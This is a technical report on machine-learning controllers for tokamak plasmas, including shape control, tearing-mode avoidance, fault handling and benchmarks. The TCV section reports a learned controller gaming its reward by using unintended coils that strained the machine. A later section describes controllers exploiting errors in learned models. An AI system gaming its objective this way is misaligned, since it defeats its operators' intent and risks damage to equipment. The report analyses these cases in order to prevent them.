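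Outside experts also saw limits. In Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*, van de Plassche, who developed the turbulence surrogate QLKNN, said that a more accurate simulator would need detailed magnetohydrodynamics and turbulence physics. Ghim Young-chul of KAIST, a South Korean university, pointed out that superconducting coils respond with a delay that TCV's copper coils don't have. ITER's coils are superconducting, so the results from TCV are weak evidence that the method would work on ITER.

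### The coils that were meant for something else

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, describes the project's best-known problem, which does not involve losing the plasma. The account comes from a 2023 interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders.

EPFL's physicists had spent years perfecting their PID controllers and doubted that a neural network could do the same job. Riedmiller recalls that they were in awe when the first successful network kept a plasma stable for two seconds. They then saw that it was using coils meant for a different purpose, which put "a lot of mechanical strain on the system". A human designer would have avoided those coils for that reason. The physicists agreed that the network had found a new control strategy, but asked the developers "please not to use it again"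 because they feared that it would eventually break the machine. The developers removed the coils from the network's control and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

This was possible because the reward was based on the plasma and had no term for the strain. Many combinations of coil currents can produce almost the same plasma shape. Suppose two coils affect the plasma equally and the controller needs a total of 100 amperes. It could put 50 amperes in each, or 1,000 in one and −900 in the other. A reward based only on shape would be the same for both. But the force between two coils is proportional to the product of their currents, so it would be 360 times as strong in the second case.

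The pseudoinverse used in conventional shape control would give 50 and 50, because it finds the smallest currents that produce the requested change. Reinforcement learning does not favor small currents unless the designers build that preference into the reward or the simulator.

Riedmiller does not give the size of the forces or mention any actual damage. The danger was to the equipment and its operating time. In its published results, the team describes a similar case, possibly the same one. TCV has two sets of coils for driving the plasma current, and the controller tended to use some of the shaping coils in place of one set, which put forces on the machine's structure. The team addressed this by adding a reward for keeping the currents in the two sets similar.

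Removing a coil is the safer remedy because the network then cannot command it. If designers add a reward instead, the controller can still accept some strain in exchange for a better shape. But both remedies depend on someone noticing the problem, and Dharna and colleagues argue that designers are most likely to leave out the limits that seem too obvious to write down.

### Raw signals on DIII-D

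Subbotin and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to magnetic control on DIII-D. Their network reads the magnetic sensors and coil currents directly and sends commands to the 18 shaping coils every 0.25 milliseconds. The training simulator included the electronics that set the coil voltages. Unlike the simulator for TCV, it also modelled the plasma's temperature and pressure. Training one controller took less than a day on a small computer cluster.

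Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, in *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, describe tests of four controllers during the 2024–2025 campaign. The first two had trained on simulated plasmas that received no beam heating and cooled during each run. Several of their tests ran outside those conditions.

One controller, trained in runs of up to one second, controlled a plasma for three seconds in shot 201382, with more heating than in its reference shot. The plasma's centre stayed on target, and control remained steady even after the operators switched off the separate fast vertical loop. But the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The plasma's pressure was higher than in training, and the controller produced about 15 percent less total coil current than in the reference shot, so the plasma expanded.

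The other controller's reference shot was not in H-mode and had only short 2-megawatt bursts of beam heating. On DIII-D, the controller controlled an H-mode plasma with 7.5 megawatts of continuous heating. The shape errors were larger than usual but disappeared when the beams were switched off.

The team trained the second pair of controllers on measured temperature and density profiles, which it multiplied by random factors and held constant during each run. These controllers kept the edge within about 1.5 centimetres of target and the centre within 1 centimetre, and the centre did not visibly move when the beam power changed. The X-point was typically off by 0.4 centimetres horizontally but as much as 4 centimetres vertically, probably because training did not cover enough variation in the current near the plasma's edge.

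Neither account reports a failed shot, which is encouraging. However, the error statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of control in 11 shots with the same target, so they leave out the handover and most transient events. The drift towards the wall is the clearest warning sign in the results.

Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a power plant should treat anything outside the training range as a failure and activate machine protection. This rule is cautious, but it would have stopped the 7.5-megawatt test, which worked. It also requires a separate way to detect that the plasma has left the training range, because the controller outputs only coil commands.

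### Changing shapes and missing sensors

Each of these controllers could hold only one target shape. Sorokin and colleagues trained a single controller on 120 shapes, chosen from more than 329,000 past DIII-D reconstructions, and switched to a new random target every quarter of a second. In simulation, its average error was 2.0 centimetres for a shape left out of training. For four extreme shapes, the average error was 3.5 to 5.2 centimetres and the X-point was up to 8.2 centimetres off, partly because the power supplies were close to their voltage limits.

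The team also trained the controller to handle broken sensors. In each training run, each of the 114 magnetic sensors had a 30 percent chance of having its readings replaced by their average for the whole run. The team did not tell the controller which sensors were missing, whereas Gupta recommends marking missing channels in disruption predictors. DIII-D operators inspect the sensors before a shot and exclude bad ones throughout, so the live tests did not show what happens when a sensor fails during a shot.

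The network has an extra output that estimates how far eight points on the plasma's edge are from their targets. Engineers can compare this estimate with an ordinary reconstruction, which makes the network easier to inspect. Training without this output raised the average shape error from 4.0 to 4.8 centimetres. The coil commands come from the same internal layer as the estimate but not from the estimate itself, so a correct estimate does not prove that the commands are right.

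The controller made two shape changes on the real machine. Sorokin and colleagues describe those results only qualitatively, so the error figures above still need testing on real plasmas.

### A controller trained in a learned model on HL-3

*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the physics simulator with a model learned from 832 past discharges. The model takes 30 milliseconds of data and predicts the plasma's current, shape and position, and the coil currents, one millisecond ahead, then uses its own predictions as input to predict further. Training a controller with this model took 22 minutes on one graphics card.

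The controller sets 17 coil voltages 1,000 times a second. It still uses a reconstruction of the plasma's shape, which a learned surrogate model calculates in 0.08 milliseconds. To respect hardware limits, software restricts each voltage to a change of 20 volts per millisecond, whatever the network outputs. The reward also penalises any coil current that crosses zero more than once, but this only influences what the network learns.

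The first series of experiments, shots 6691 to 6698, took place while HL-3's fast vertical control system was still under development. Only three of the eight shots gave useful tests, and the network was in control for 100 milliseconds in each. Disruptions often followed soon after the conventional controller took over again. Wu and colleagues attribute them to that controller's limited ability to suppress the remaining voltage variations. This is plausible, but the conventional controller started from the plasma state and voltages that the network had left, so any such system also has to get the handover right.

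The same network ran again after the vertical system had improved. Three of five shots gave useful tests, lasting 100, 260 and 400 milliseconds, and none disrupted. In seven of the 13 shots across both series, the network never took control. In the longest test it followed the four shape targets well, but the plasma's position stayed slightly off target.

The network could also reach a target it had not trained on. In shot 6698, the team lowered the target for triangularity, which measures how D-shaped the plasma is, by 0.2. Upper triangularity fell from 0.235 to 0.131 (target 0.128), and lower triangularity fell from 0.589 to 0.423 (target 0.396). This is a new capability for HL-3, whose usual controller regulates only current and position, but the results don't show an advantage over conventional shape control on other machines.

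The learned model was less reliable at higher currents. After training on plasmas of 300,000 to 600,000 amperes, it underestimated the current in a 700,000-ampere shot by about 150,000 amperes. Adding two to four shots at the higher current to the training data cut the error by about 90 percent. A controller for that current would also need retraining.

The controller may also learn to exploit mistakes in the model. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that learned to play the video game Doom inside a learned copy of the game. It found movements that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, but these worked only in the copy. To check for such mistakes on HL-3, Wu and colleagues fed the voltages from the real shots back into their model, and its predictions followed the measurements closely. This is good evidence that the model is accurate for the states reached in those shots, but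 the check could be done only after the shots had been run.

### Keeping the classical controller on MAST Upgrade

Another approach uses a network only to update $T$, the table of sensitivities in conventional shape control. The MAST Upgrade tokamak normally uses a few tables calculated before the shot, each for a set phase of it. If the plasma departs from the plan, the table is no longer accurate.

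Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, report the first live test of tables that update during the shot. Their networks predict seven shape quantities $y_i$ from the coil currents, the plasma current and a few numbers describing the plasma's internal profiles. The software changes each coil current $I_j$ slightly and sees how the predictions move:

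$$T_{ij} \approx \frac{y_i(I_j+\Delta I_j)-y_i(I_j)}{\Delta I_j}$$

The control system calculates the pseudoinverse and uses it as usual. A new table arrives about every 5 milliseconds, while the conventional controller keeps its existing gains and protection limits and runs 10,000 times a second.

A network can predict the shape well and still get these slopes wrong. *Real-Time Applicability of Emulated Virtual Circuits for Tokamak Plasma Shape Control* (Cavestany, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested this by requesting movements of 5 millimetres in 380 simulated plasmas, then solving the Grad–Shafranov equation to find the actual movement. The errors were typically 5 to 10 percent, or 0.25 to 0.5 millimetres, compared with about 1 percent for tables from the physics code. These figures describe average performance before a shot, and the system does not calculate an uncertainty for each table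 while the plasma is running.

Feedback makes an error of this size tolerable. If a correction is 10 percent too small, the next measurement shows the remaining error and the controller corrects that as well. Feedback cannot remove an error in the measured shape itself, and it does not help with a quantity that nobody is controlling. The four live shots included possible examples of both:

| Shot | Task for the live tables | Result |
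|---|---|---|
| 53996 | Hold three shape quantities constant | Ran to its planned end |
| 54000 | Change the shape and sweep the exhaust outward | Followed the targets until a protection system ended the shot at 563 ms |
| 54002 | Control six quantities while stretching the plasma | Completed the change, then lost shape control at about 380 ms |
| 54168 | Control all seven quantities | Reached the planned ramp-down, with two temporary departures from the targets |

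The protection system in shot 54000 guards small electrical probes in the wall. Amorisco and colleagues suspect a bias in the real-time estimate of where the exhaust lands, rather than a problem with the new tables. Other attempts at similar plasmas in the same session had reached the same limit.

In shot 54002, the plasma interacted with the "nose" at the entrance to the divertor, which the simulation before the shot had not predicted. The controller was not regulating the plasma's position there, so the plasma near the nose could move while the controlled quantities stayed near their targets. This controller was conventional, but as with the coils on TCV, the problem arose because its targets left something out.

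The experiments were not meant to show that live tables outperform the old ones, and there was no machine time for a fair comparison. The tables could also be improved, because they used profile values from earlier shots and ignored currents induced in the vessel.

### What engineers can check before a shot

With all three designs, engineers can simulate a planned shot, measure the computing time and enforce limits on the final commands. The designs differ in how directly engineers can check whether the network's output is correct.

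| Design | Useful checks before a shot | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Controller trained in a physics simulator (TCV, DIII-D) | Test it in a different simulator, with varied plasmas and missing sensors | No single correct command to compare with |
| Controller trained in a learned model (HL-3) | Test the model on held-out shots and the controller inside the model | Few data on states that past controllers never reached |
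| Learned sensitivity table (MAST Upgrade) | Compare each table with the physics code for the planned plasmas | The real plasma may leave the plan |

For DIII-D, Sorokin and colleagues used a second simulator that connects directly to the machine's control software. A second simulator can reveal that a controller depends on a quirk of its training simulator, but not an error that both simulators share. A physics simulator could provide the same kind of check for HL-3's controller, though running it would use up some of the time the learned model saves.

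Before the live tests on MAST Upgrade, the new system ran during ordinary shots without controlling anything, and the team recorded the coil currents it would have requested. Engineers could test a reinforcement-learning controller the same way, but the results would be harder to judge. A command that differs from the conventional controller's might be a mistake or an equally good solution, and the plasma would be responding to the conventional controller. A sensitivity table has a definite reference value for each plasma state, so engineers can measure its error directly. They can also use the new tables for some shape quantities and keep the old ones for the rest, as the team did in the first shot.

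A controller that trains quickly still needs these checks. Wu and colleagues note that ITER may run shots as little as 30 minutes apart, and they present their 22-minute training time as fast enough. Operators who trained a new controller between two such shots would have eight minutes left to test it.

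## Can machine learning keep a plasma away from instabilities?

In two series of experiments on DIII-D, learned controllers kept plasmas free of tearing modes in conditions where earlier shots had developed them. The evidence comes from only a few shots, and some of the controlled plasmas still disrupted. If this kind of control fails, the main risks are damage to the machine and lost operating time.

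Prevention matters because a tearing mode is hard to remove once it has grown. The pressure gradient drives part of the plasma's current. A tearing mode creates a magnetic island that flattens the pressure locally and removes this current there, making the island grow further. In ITER's baseline plasma, the surface most at risk will be close to the wall and the rotation will be slow, so an island could easily lock in place and cause a disruption.

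### Training a controller to avoid tearing modes

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to raise the plasma's pressure without causing a tearing mode. Physics codes for tearing stability are far too slow to use in training, so the controller learned by interacting with a neural network trained on past DIII-D shots. Given the plasma's profiles and a proposed command, the network predicts two quantities 25 milliseconds ahead: the normalised pressure $\beta_N$, which is the pressure relative to the machine's magnetic field and plasma current, and the "tearability" $T$, a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a tearing mode is.

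The controller receives five profiles: electron density, electron temperature, ion rotation, safety factor and pressure. It sets the total beam power and the triangularity of the upper half of the plasma. Its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T < k\\ k - T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $k$ is the highest tearability the designers will accept. Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and $\beta_N$ is 2.3. At a tearability of 0.49 the reward is 2.3, but at 0.51 it is −0.01. Training therefore favours staying below the threshold over gaining a little more pressure.

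Cutting the beam power whenever the risk of a tearing mode rises would not always work, because lower pressure makes one more likely in some plasmas. Seo and colleagues give this as a reason for using a controller that can adjust power and plasma shape together.

They tested versions with three different thresholds:

| Shot | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, $\beta_N$ target 1.7 | Stable |
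| 193273 | Conventional, $\beta_N$ target 2.3 | Tearing mode at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Learned, $k$ = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Learned, $k$ = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the flat-top |
| 193281 | Learned, $k$ = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, but with high tearability |
| 193282 | Learned, with microwave heating added | Disruption after a loss of plasma current control |

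The most cautious controller, with $k$ at 0.2, failed because its training had left out the minimum beam power that the operators set to keep the plasma in H-mode. The controller often reduced the power to this minimum. The predictor forecast the instability about 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but by then the controller could not lower the power any further. Seo and colleagues say the loss of current control in shot 193282 was not directly related to the learned controller.

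Two of the four controlled shots in the table therefore reached their planned end. Earlier in the session, every shot except 193266 had disrupted. The comparison somewhat favours the new controller, because Seo and colleagues counted a shot as uncontrolled if a tearing mode began before the network took over, so only plasmas that survived their early phase counted as controlled.

The low tearability in shot 193280 is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the score came from the same predictor used to train the controller. The magnetic measurements are more convincing. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues report in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* that these measurements showed no tearing mode in the controlled shot.

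### How a controller can exploit the predictor's mistakes

As with the learned model on HL-3, a controller may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes by choosing commands that look safe but are not. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) call this model exploitation in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*.

Even random errors can cause it. Suppose 100 possible commands all have a true risk of 0.5, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 0.25 on average, so a controller that always picks the lowest prediction will appear to halve the risk when the true risk is still 0.5.

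Seo and colleagues limited the problem by starting each training step from profiles measured in a real shot and looking only 25 milliseconds ahead, so errors had less chance to build up than in a long simulated run. They also checked that the controlled shots stayed within the range of the predictor's training data, though this check would not reveal an error inside that range.

Another of their tests has the same weakness as the tearability score. In 1,000 random samples from past shots, the controller's commands lowered the tearability in 98.6 percent of the unstable cases. But the predictor calculated those outcomes, so a controller that had learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes could have scored just as well.

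Sonker and colleagues used 25 networks instead of one, and picked one at random for each simulated run. A command that works only because of one network's mistake then earns less reward on average, though mistakes shared by all 25 remain a problem. Engineers can also test a controller by changing the simulator after training. Choi, Nam and Seo did this in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026), with a controller for the plasma's stored energy and safety factor. It still responded appropriately when they added measurement errors and altered the physics model. This is good evidence that the controller had not just memorised one simulator, but they did not test it on a real plasma.

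### PACMAN, a framework for many models

Researchers have mostly built learned controllers as separate demonstrations. The DIII-D framework from *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, mentioned earlier, can run many of them in one system. It is called PACMAN, short for Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning, and has four blocks, which run in order:

- The input block collects the latest measurements and checks them for errors.
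- The model block runs the learned models, such as instability predictors.
- The controller block turns the models' outputs into requests for the actuators.
- The output block checks for conflicting requests, applies limits and passes the commands to lower-level software.

Models in the same block cannot exchange results, and neither can controllers. This makes it easier to add or replace one without changing the others, and would allow them to run in parallel in future. A typical cycle takes about 20 milliseconds, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026).

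The framework's designers describe five experiments:

| Purpose | What it commands | Time to run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Control pressure and an internal barrier to heat loss | Beam and microwave power | 0.8 ms |
| Avoid tearing modes | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms |
| Predict ELMs | Nothing directly | 0.2 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Beam power | 0.65 ms |
| Control plasma profiles | Beam power and torque, microwave power, gas | 15 ms |

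In the first experiment, a network trained by reinforcement learning set the heating power directly, within fixed limits. In the others, a learned model supplied a prediction or a description of the plasma to a separate algorithm. The ELM predictor needed a 2-millisecond cycle, while the first controller ran every 50 milliseconds. The experiments are good evidence that one framework can run very different models on a real tokamak, but they were not designed to compare those models with conventional controllers.

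### Predicting when a tearing mode will start

PACMAN's tearing-mode controller relies on a survival model, a type of statistical model that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients will live. Here the event is the start of a tearing mode instead of a death. If $\tau$ is the time until the event and $x$ is the present state of the plasma, the risk within a chosen time $h$ is

$$r(h) = P(\tau \le h \mid x) = 1 - S(h \mid x)$$

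where $S$ is the probability that the plasma stays free of tearing modes for longer than $h$.

During training, the model receives the plasma's state, the time left in the recorded sequence, and whether the sequence ended in a tearing mode. Shots without a tearing mode are also useful, because the model can learn from a two-second recording that the plasma lasted at least that long, without treating it as stable forever.

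The DIII-D model represents the time until a tearing mode with a mixture of two log-normal curves. For a single such curve,

$$r(h) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln h - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the network calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the plasma's state. Suppose the median time is one second and $\sigma$ is 1. The risk is then 5 percent within 0.2 seconds, 24 percent within half a second and 50 percent within one second. An alarm threshold of 10 percent therefore means little unless the operators also specify the time. In PACMAN, the user chooses it.

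In *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 6,050 DIII-D shots, 1,476 of which had tearing modes. Its inputs include the seven plasma profiles that the RTCAKENN network estimates in real time. Its AUC was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. At an alarm threshold of 20 percent, the model predicted most tearing modes more than 500 milliseconds ahead.

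Farre-Kaga and colleagues measured warning time more strictly than many disruption studies do. They counted it from the last time the risk crossed the threshold before the tearing mode, so an early alarm that later stopped did not lengthen the warning.

They also left out the magnetic signals used to identify tearing modes in the recordings. Otherwise the model might have learned to detect a mode that had already begun. Without these signals, however, the model cannot directly detect other magnetic disturbances that might trigger a tearing mode.

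To see what drives the predictions, the team calculated Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the model's inputs. A hotter core raised the predicted risk, while faster core rotation usually lowered it. The rotation result fits existing physics. But Shapley values explain the model's output and do not establish what caused a tearing mode in the plasma. They are also harder to interpret when inputs are closely related, as pressure, density and temperature are.

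### Redirecting the microwaves

Microwaves can replace the current that an island removes by driving current at the surface where the island would form. Operators could aim some of them there all the time, but *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D* points out that this uses more power than necessary. PACMAN's controller instead uses the microwaves to drive current elsewhere in the plasma until the predicted risk rises. It redirects one gyrotron, or microwave source, when the risk exceeds 10 percent and a second when it exceeds 20 percent.

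A filter smooths the predicted risk so that one bad measurement does not move the mirrors unnecessarily. As an example, suppose the filter is

$$y_n = 0.3x_n + 0.7y_{n-1}$$

where $x_n$ is the latest prediction, $y_n$ is the smoothed risk and $y_{n-1}$ is its previous value. If the prediction jumps from 0 to 35 percent and stays there, the smoothed risk rises over several cycles:

| Cycle | Predicted risk | Smoothed risk | Gyrotrons redirected |
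|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 35% | 10.5% | 1 |
| 2 | 35% | 17.9% | 1 |
| 3 | 35% | 23.0% | 2 |

Without the filter, the controller would redirect both gyrotrons in the first cycle. The filter delays redirecting the second gyrotron by two 20-millisecond cycles, or 40 milliseconds, but with the filter a single false reading of 35 percent would redirect only one gyrotron, for one cycle.

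Smoothing causes a much longer delay when the predicted risk is only slightly above a threshold. If the prediction jumps from 0 to 21 percent, the smoothed value takes nine cycles, or 180 milliseconds, to pass 20 percent. Farre-Kaga and colleagues estimate that the controller then needs around 200 milliseconds to redirect the microwaves and affect the plasma. A warning of 500 milliseconds leaves enough time for both the smoothing and the controller's response. But one of the researchers told Nuclear News that the warning in one experiment was about 200 milliseconds, which would leave no time for smoothing.

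Farre-Kaga and colleagues tested the model on 11 shots in a high-performance plasma prone to tearing modes and count nine of its predictions (82 percent) as correct. In the other two shots, the team had lowered the plasma current, and a different kind of magnetic disturbance set off a tearing mode. The model missed both because it did not receive the magnetic signals that would have revealed the disturbance.

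The 82 percent figure needs some caution. In three of the nine successes, the model gave a warning, the controller redirected the microwaves and no tearing mode appeared, which is also what would have happened after a false alarm.

The comparison between shots is better evidence that the controller worked. The first three shots developed tearing modes, as predicted. Three later shots repeated the unstable conditions with the controller redirecting the microwaves, and none developed a tearing mode. If the controller had made no difference, chance alone would produce this split about one time in 20. Rothstein and colleagues say the other actuators stayed constant, which makes it more likely that the microwaves were responsible.

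### When data are missing or commands conflict

PACMAN has several safeguards separate from the machine's protection systems. It checks, for example, whether the equilibrium reconstruction found a solution, whether the temperatures are above zero and whether a measurement is too old. If an essential input fails a check, the model does not run and its controller sends no command. If two controllers send conflicting requests to the same actuator, the output block sends neither and informs the operators. The output block also keeps beam power, microwave power, gas valve voltages, mirror angles and some coil currents within fixed limits.

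Input checks are better at catching impossible data than plausible errors. RTCAKENN's checks missed the software bug in its first live use, and the profiles it produced still looked reasonable. The tearing-mode predictor uses RTCAKENN's profiles, so a similar error could pass the checks and distort the predicted risk.

Limits on commands can also interfere with control, as the minimum beam power did in shot 193277. Removing that limit might have let the plasma drop out of H-mode, so it is better to train the controller with the same limits. The controller could then learn to act before its commands reach them.

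PACMAN's designers acknowledge that "inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action". If the temperature data fail just as a tearing mode becomes likely, the controller sends no command, and the microwaves may keep heating the wrong place while an island forms. A conflict between controllers can have a similar result. If one requests less beam power to avoid an instability and another requests more to raise the pressure, sending neither prevents the reduction needed to avoid the instability.

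To handle conflicts, the designers suggest letting one controller set the basic power level while another adds a small correction. For missing data, they suggest default actions, such as a planned ramp-down. A ramp-down could be safer than doing nothing if the plasma is deteriorating, but it can itself cause a disruption and would be a poor response to a brief sensor fault in a healthy plasma. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a protection system that mistook a rapid change in plasma current for a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption.

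### Working around failed hardware

Gyrotrons often fail during a shot. If a controller depends on a particular one, the plasma may lose heating or protection where it needs them. *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* describes software called ECHO that avoids this dependence. Operators or another controller specify how much microwave heating they want at each distance from the plasma's centre, and ECHO calculates how to produce it with whichever gyrotrons are available.

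A surrogate model predicts where each gyrotron's microwaves would heat the plasma for many possible mirror angles. It makes 245 predictions in about 0.3 milliseconds, compared with about 50 milliseconds for the real-time physics code. A search program then tries different combinations of angles and power. It keeps the best ones, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats this 25 times. The search takes about 17 milliseconds.

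When a gyrotron fails, ECHO sets that gyrotron's power to zero in the calculation and searches again on the next cycle. Suppose five 1-megawatt gyrotrons are running at 80 percent power, for a total of 4 megawatts. If one fails, the other four can supply the same total at full power, though they may not match the requested profile exactly. If all five were already at full power, the plasma would lose a fifth of its microwave heating whatever the software did. ITER will have more than 40 gyrotrons, according to *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025), so losing one should matter less there.

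The evidence from real faults is limited. In shot 205838, a gyrotron happened to fail as the requested profile changed. ECHO quickly found a new arrangement for the remaining four, although the mirrors took about 150 milliseconds to settle. In shot 205907, ECHO again calculated new settings after a failure, but the mirrors did not respond because of a separate error. ECHO's designers therefore call the second case a simulated demonstration. It also exposed a weakness in the software, which assumes that the mirrors will move as requested.

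In a separate shot, electron temperature measurements confirmed that the heating was centred close to where ECHO had aimed it. Researchers have since used the software for other purposes. In the talk *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein (2026) reported using it with a learned model of impurities to keep a build-up of argon from degrading the plasma.

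A power plant would also need to handle several faults at once. Kim, Bortolon and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Advances Toward Intelligent Tokamak Operation*, propose combining reconstructed sensor signals with software such as ECHO. But *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) simulated control of a plasma in a future power plant and found that some pairs of faults caused the controller to fail, even though it had handled each fault alone.

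The same study found a similar problem with disturbances in the plasma. The controller corrected single disturbances within 0.4 seconds. A larger, combined disturbance pushed the plasma outside the surrogate model's training range and brought a coil close to its voltage limit. The plasma oscillated for about half a second before recovering. Testing disturbances one at a time could therefore make a controller look more robust than it is.

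### What an offline benchmark can show

Tokamak time is scarce, so researchers often compare controllers using recorded data and learned models. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) presents RL4F, a public benchmark for such comparisons. It tests how well a controller can follow requested profiles of rotation, density, temperature and pressure by adjusting the beams, microwaves and gas.

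The benchmark starts with 25 networks trained on about 18,000 DIII-D shots. Bao and colleagues replayed the commands from 5,882 real shots through these networks and recorded the predicted plasma as training data. Algorithms learn from this data without trying out commands on the networks. The researchers then test the finished controllers on the same networks, using 300 held-back shots.

None of the 12 algorithms did best on every task. RAMBO had the lowest error for rotation, but its errors for density and temperature were 2.3 and 3.4 times those of the best algorithms. MOPO, which penalises commands whose effects are uncertain, did best on temperature and pressure.

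These scores help compare algorithms under identical conditions without running experiments. A controller that cannot follow a target even in the model is a poor candidate for an experiment. But the same networks generated the training data and produced the scores, so the scores cannot reveal errors in the networks. The small statistical uncertainties that Bao and colleagues report cover variation between test shots, not the difference between the model and DIII-D. The score also has no term for tearing modes, disruptions or damage to hardware.

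Even the ranking of algorithms may depend heavily on the details of the test. Sonker and colleagues had earlier compared these 12 algorithms and one other on rotation control, using a similar learned model of DIII-D. They trained on data from real shots and tested on only three similar ones. The rankings were very different:

| Algorithm | Rank in the earlier test (of 13) | Rank in RL4F (of 12) |
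|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 4 |
| MOBILE | 3 | 12 |
| RAMBO | 5 | 1 |
| COMBO | 7 | 2 |
| MOPO | 12 | 3 |

Sonker and colleagues then tried their PPO controller on DIII-D, in shot 203022. In simulation it had followed the requested rotation closely. In the experiment, the rotation responded to changes in the target but stayed consistently off it. Near the end, rotation in the core jumped for unknown reasons, then moved back towards the target without any correction from the controller.

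They attribute much of the gap to the measurements. The model was trained on smooth profiles calculated after each shot, while the live controller received noisier estimates from RTCAKENN. The model also left out actuator delays. Some gyrotrons and beams malfunctioned during the session, and DIII-D had changed over the decade or more in which the training data accumulated. Only one shot has been published, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed to the error.

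## What can a wrong prediction or command damage, and what stands in its way?

A wrong output from a learned model is much more likely to damage the tokamak or stop it running than to hurt people, because a disturbed fusion plasma cools and goes out. At ITER, two systems separate from the plasma control system will protect the machine and the people around it, and published descriptions of them mention no machine learning. The main weaknesses are disruptions predicted too late or not at all, and sensor faults that feed wrong data to several systems at once.

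### Harm to people

In a fission reactor, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split others, so the reaction can speed up if control fails. Fusion has no such chain reaction, because its neutrons leave the plasma without causing more fusion. The nuclei also fuse only while the plasma stays extremely hot. ITER's plasma will contain only about a third of a gram of fuel at any moment, while a fission core holds enough to run for a year or more.

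A plasma that heats itself can briefly produce more power than planned, because hotter fuel fuses faster. But the extra pressure pushes the plasma towards its stability limits, and a disruption would end the reaction.

Four other hazards remain:

- Tritium is radioactive, and people can inhale it or absorb it as water.
- Neutrons make the wall and structure radioactive, and erosion turns some of that material into dust.
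- ITER's magnets will store about 51 gigajoules, which could melt metal if an electrical fault released it in one place.
- Cooling water that leaks into the vessel can turn to steam, raise the pressure and stir up dust and tritium.

A control error could contribute to the last of these if a disruption damaged a cooled part of the wall. The radioactive material would still have to get past the vessel and the building's other barriers to reach the public. Fusion Energy Insights' *Safety and Risk Considerations for Fusion Power Plants* (2022) cites Sally Forbes, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), who said studies had found that even extreme hypothetical accidents would affect the public much less than the worst fission accidents. Those studies covered early concepts, so their findings may not hold for a finished plant, which will contain more tritium and other radioactive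 material than today's experiments.

Runaway electrons can also put maintenance workers at risk by making tungsten radioactive. When the electrons hit the metal, they produce high-energy X-rays that can knock neutrons out of its nuclei. *Runaway electron-induced plasma facing component damage in tokamaks* (Ratynskaia, Hoelzl et al., 2025) reports signs of this in WEST's wall. Radioactivity from runaway beams could matter when ITER replaces its temporary wall, because the project wants people to be able to work inside the vessel then. At full fusion power, fusion neutrons should produce far more radioactivity.

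### Heat, forces and runaway electrons

The energy in ITER's plasma will be much greater than in any present machine. *Modelling of shattered pellet injection experiments on the ASDEX Upgrade tokamak* (2023) compares it with JET's:

| | JET | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in the plasma | up to 12 MJ | up to 350 MJ |
| Magnetic energy linked to the plasma current | about 10 MJ | up to 1,300 MJ |

The 350 megajoules in ITER's plasma is roughly the energy in ten litres of petrol. The danger comes from how quickly the plasma releases that energy and where. ITER is larger than JET and should lose its heat somewhat more slowly, but the study's predicted peak power per square metre is still about four times as high.

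Engineers estimate whether a brief burst of heat will melt a surface from

$$F = \frac{E}{A\sqrt{t}}$$

where $E$ is the energy, $A$ the area it hits and $t$ the duration. Ratynskaia and colleagues give melting limits of about 20 for beryllium and 50 for tungsten, in megajoules per square metre per square root of a second. One megajoule spread over a square metre in a millisecond gives 32, enough to melt beryllium but not tungsten. Over 50 milliseconds, the same energy gives 4.5 and melts neither.

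The damage to JET's beryllium wall is well documented. *Overview of damage to beryllium limiters by unmitigated disruptions and runaway electrons* (Jepu, Widdowson and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the melting at the top of the vessel to 29 shots. Magnetic forces pushed the molten metal across the tiles, and cameras recorded droplets falling from them. Estimates of the beryllium lost from these tiles range from 18 to 129 grams. Most of the droplets stuck firmly where they landed, so they added little loose dust. Researchers had provoked most of the disruptions deliberately, so the damage shows what an unmitigated disruption can do but can't be used to estimate how often control fails.

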